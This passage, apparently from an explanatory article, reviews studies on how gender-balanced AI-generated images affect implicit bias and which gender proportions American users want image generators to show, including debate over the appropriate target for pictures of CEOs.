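| 2 | 523 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 525 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

Only the first reduction was statistically significant. Study 2 also had a group that took the test without seeing any pictures, and the reduction compared with that group was 0.21, which just reached significance. The effect disappeared in Study 3. Sim and colleagues suggest that news about diversity programmes may have worn participants out, since the study ran shortly after the 2025 US presidential inauguration. They did not test this, and a simpler explanation is that the true effect is very small or zero. The average of the three comparisons in the table, weighted by sample size, is about 0.11, which could still be due to chance.

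Balanced pictures, with two men and two women for each job, did not reduce implicit bias in either study that tested them. Stereotyped pictures, which only Study 1 tested, did not increase it. None of the pictures in Study 1 changed what people said when asked directly whether men are more brilliant.

These results are compatible with those of AlDahoul and colleagues, because someone can revise a guess about how many accountants are men after seeing images of six accountants without changing a lifelong association between men and genius. There is therefore fairly good evidence that pictures affect estimates of who does a job, but only weak evidence that a short session changes implicit bias. Neither study tested the effects of years of exposure, which concern critics most.

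### Which mix do people want?

In Study 3, Sim and colleagues also asked people to choose a rule for how image generators should show men and women at work.

| Preferred rule | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Match the real proportions | 44% |
| Show equal numbers | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| Counter the stereotype | 4% |
| Exaggerate the real gap | 1.3% |

The counter-stereotyped rule was probably less popular because of its wording. The rule was described as showing more women than men in different professions to reduce inequality, but the pictures in the experiment also included men in jobs that mostly employ women. Some people who rejected the rule might have been happy with pictures of male nurses.

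Preferences also depended on what people had just seen. Women who had seen only pictures of objects most often chose real-world proportions, while those who had seen balanced or counter-stereotyped pictures favoured equal numbers. Most men preferred real-world proportions whatever they had seen.

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, found much less support for equal numbers. They first asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men or women in six groups: CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers, thieves and terrorists. They mixed in unrelated questions to hide the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 pictures of one of the groups and chose the most appropriate. Each picture showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten.

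About 26% of participants chose exactly the proportion they had estimated, and many others came within one person of it. Only 5% chose an even split when they believed the real one was uneven. Another 12% wanted the less common gender in the majority, and 14% wanted only the typical gender, such as ten male firefighters. The last group may have wanted a recognizable example more than a fair sample, like some of Barve and colleagues' participants.

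The gap between 32.4% and 5% probably comes from differences in the questions. Equal numbers sound fair as a general rule, but people choosing a particular picture had ten other options, including some that only mildly corrected the imbalance. For CEOs, participants estimated that 80% are men, but on average chose a picture with about 66%. Nearly two-thirds chose a smaller share of men than they had estimated, and only 18% matched their estimate exactly. The study's title therefore describes the results for firefighters better than those for CEOs.

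The "real" proportions in this study are also what participants believed, and AlDahoul and colleagues found that generated pictures can change such beliefs. If a system keeps drawing male accountants, users may come to think more accountants are men, and then judge the system's pictures about right.

### Five answers for ten CEOs

A developer that wants to improve its pictures of CEOs could therefore aim for very different results.

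| Women among ten CEOs | Standard it would meet |
|---|---|
| 1 | The share among the 500 largest US companies, about 10% |
| 2 | What Richter and colleagues' participants believed |
| 3 or 4 | What they considered appropriate, on average |
| 5 | Equal shares |
| 10 | The counter-stereotyped pictures that Sim and colleagues tested |

A system that went from showing no women to showing three would please many of these users but still fail an audit based on equal shares. Showing five would earn it a perfect entropy score, but that is more women than most participants thought appropriate. Developers who rewrite prompts also have to choose between matching users' preferences and showing equal shares.

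User surveys cannot settle which target is right, because a majority may prefer pictures that help to keep women out of a profession. Richter and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to depart from what users want, but argue that it should then state the value judgement openly. Both surveys covered only gender and only Americans, so they provide little evidence about what users elsewhere want or about preferences on race.

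Another response is to let users choose the mix of race and gender. AlDahoul and colleagues trained 12 adapted versions of SDXL, one for each combination of six racial groups and two genders. For each picture, their system selects a version at random, in proportions the user sets. When the target was equal shares, women rose from 5% to 50% of the doctors pictured. The racial shares were less exact, with 28% of the doctors classified as Middle Eastern and 6% as Latino when each group should have been about 17%, though the classifier was least accurate at identifying those two groups.

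A setting like this helps people who know the pictures are skewed and care enough to use it. The developer still has to choose a default for everyone else.
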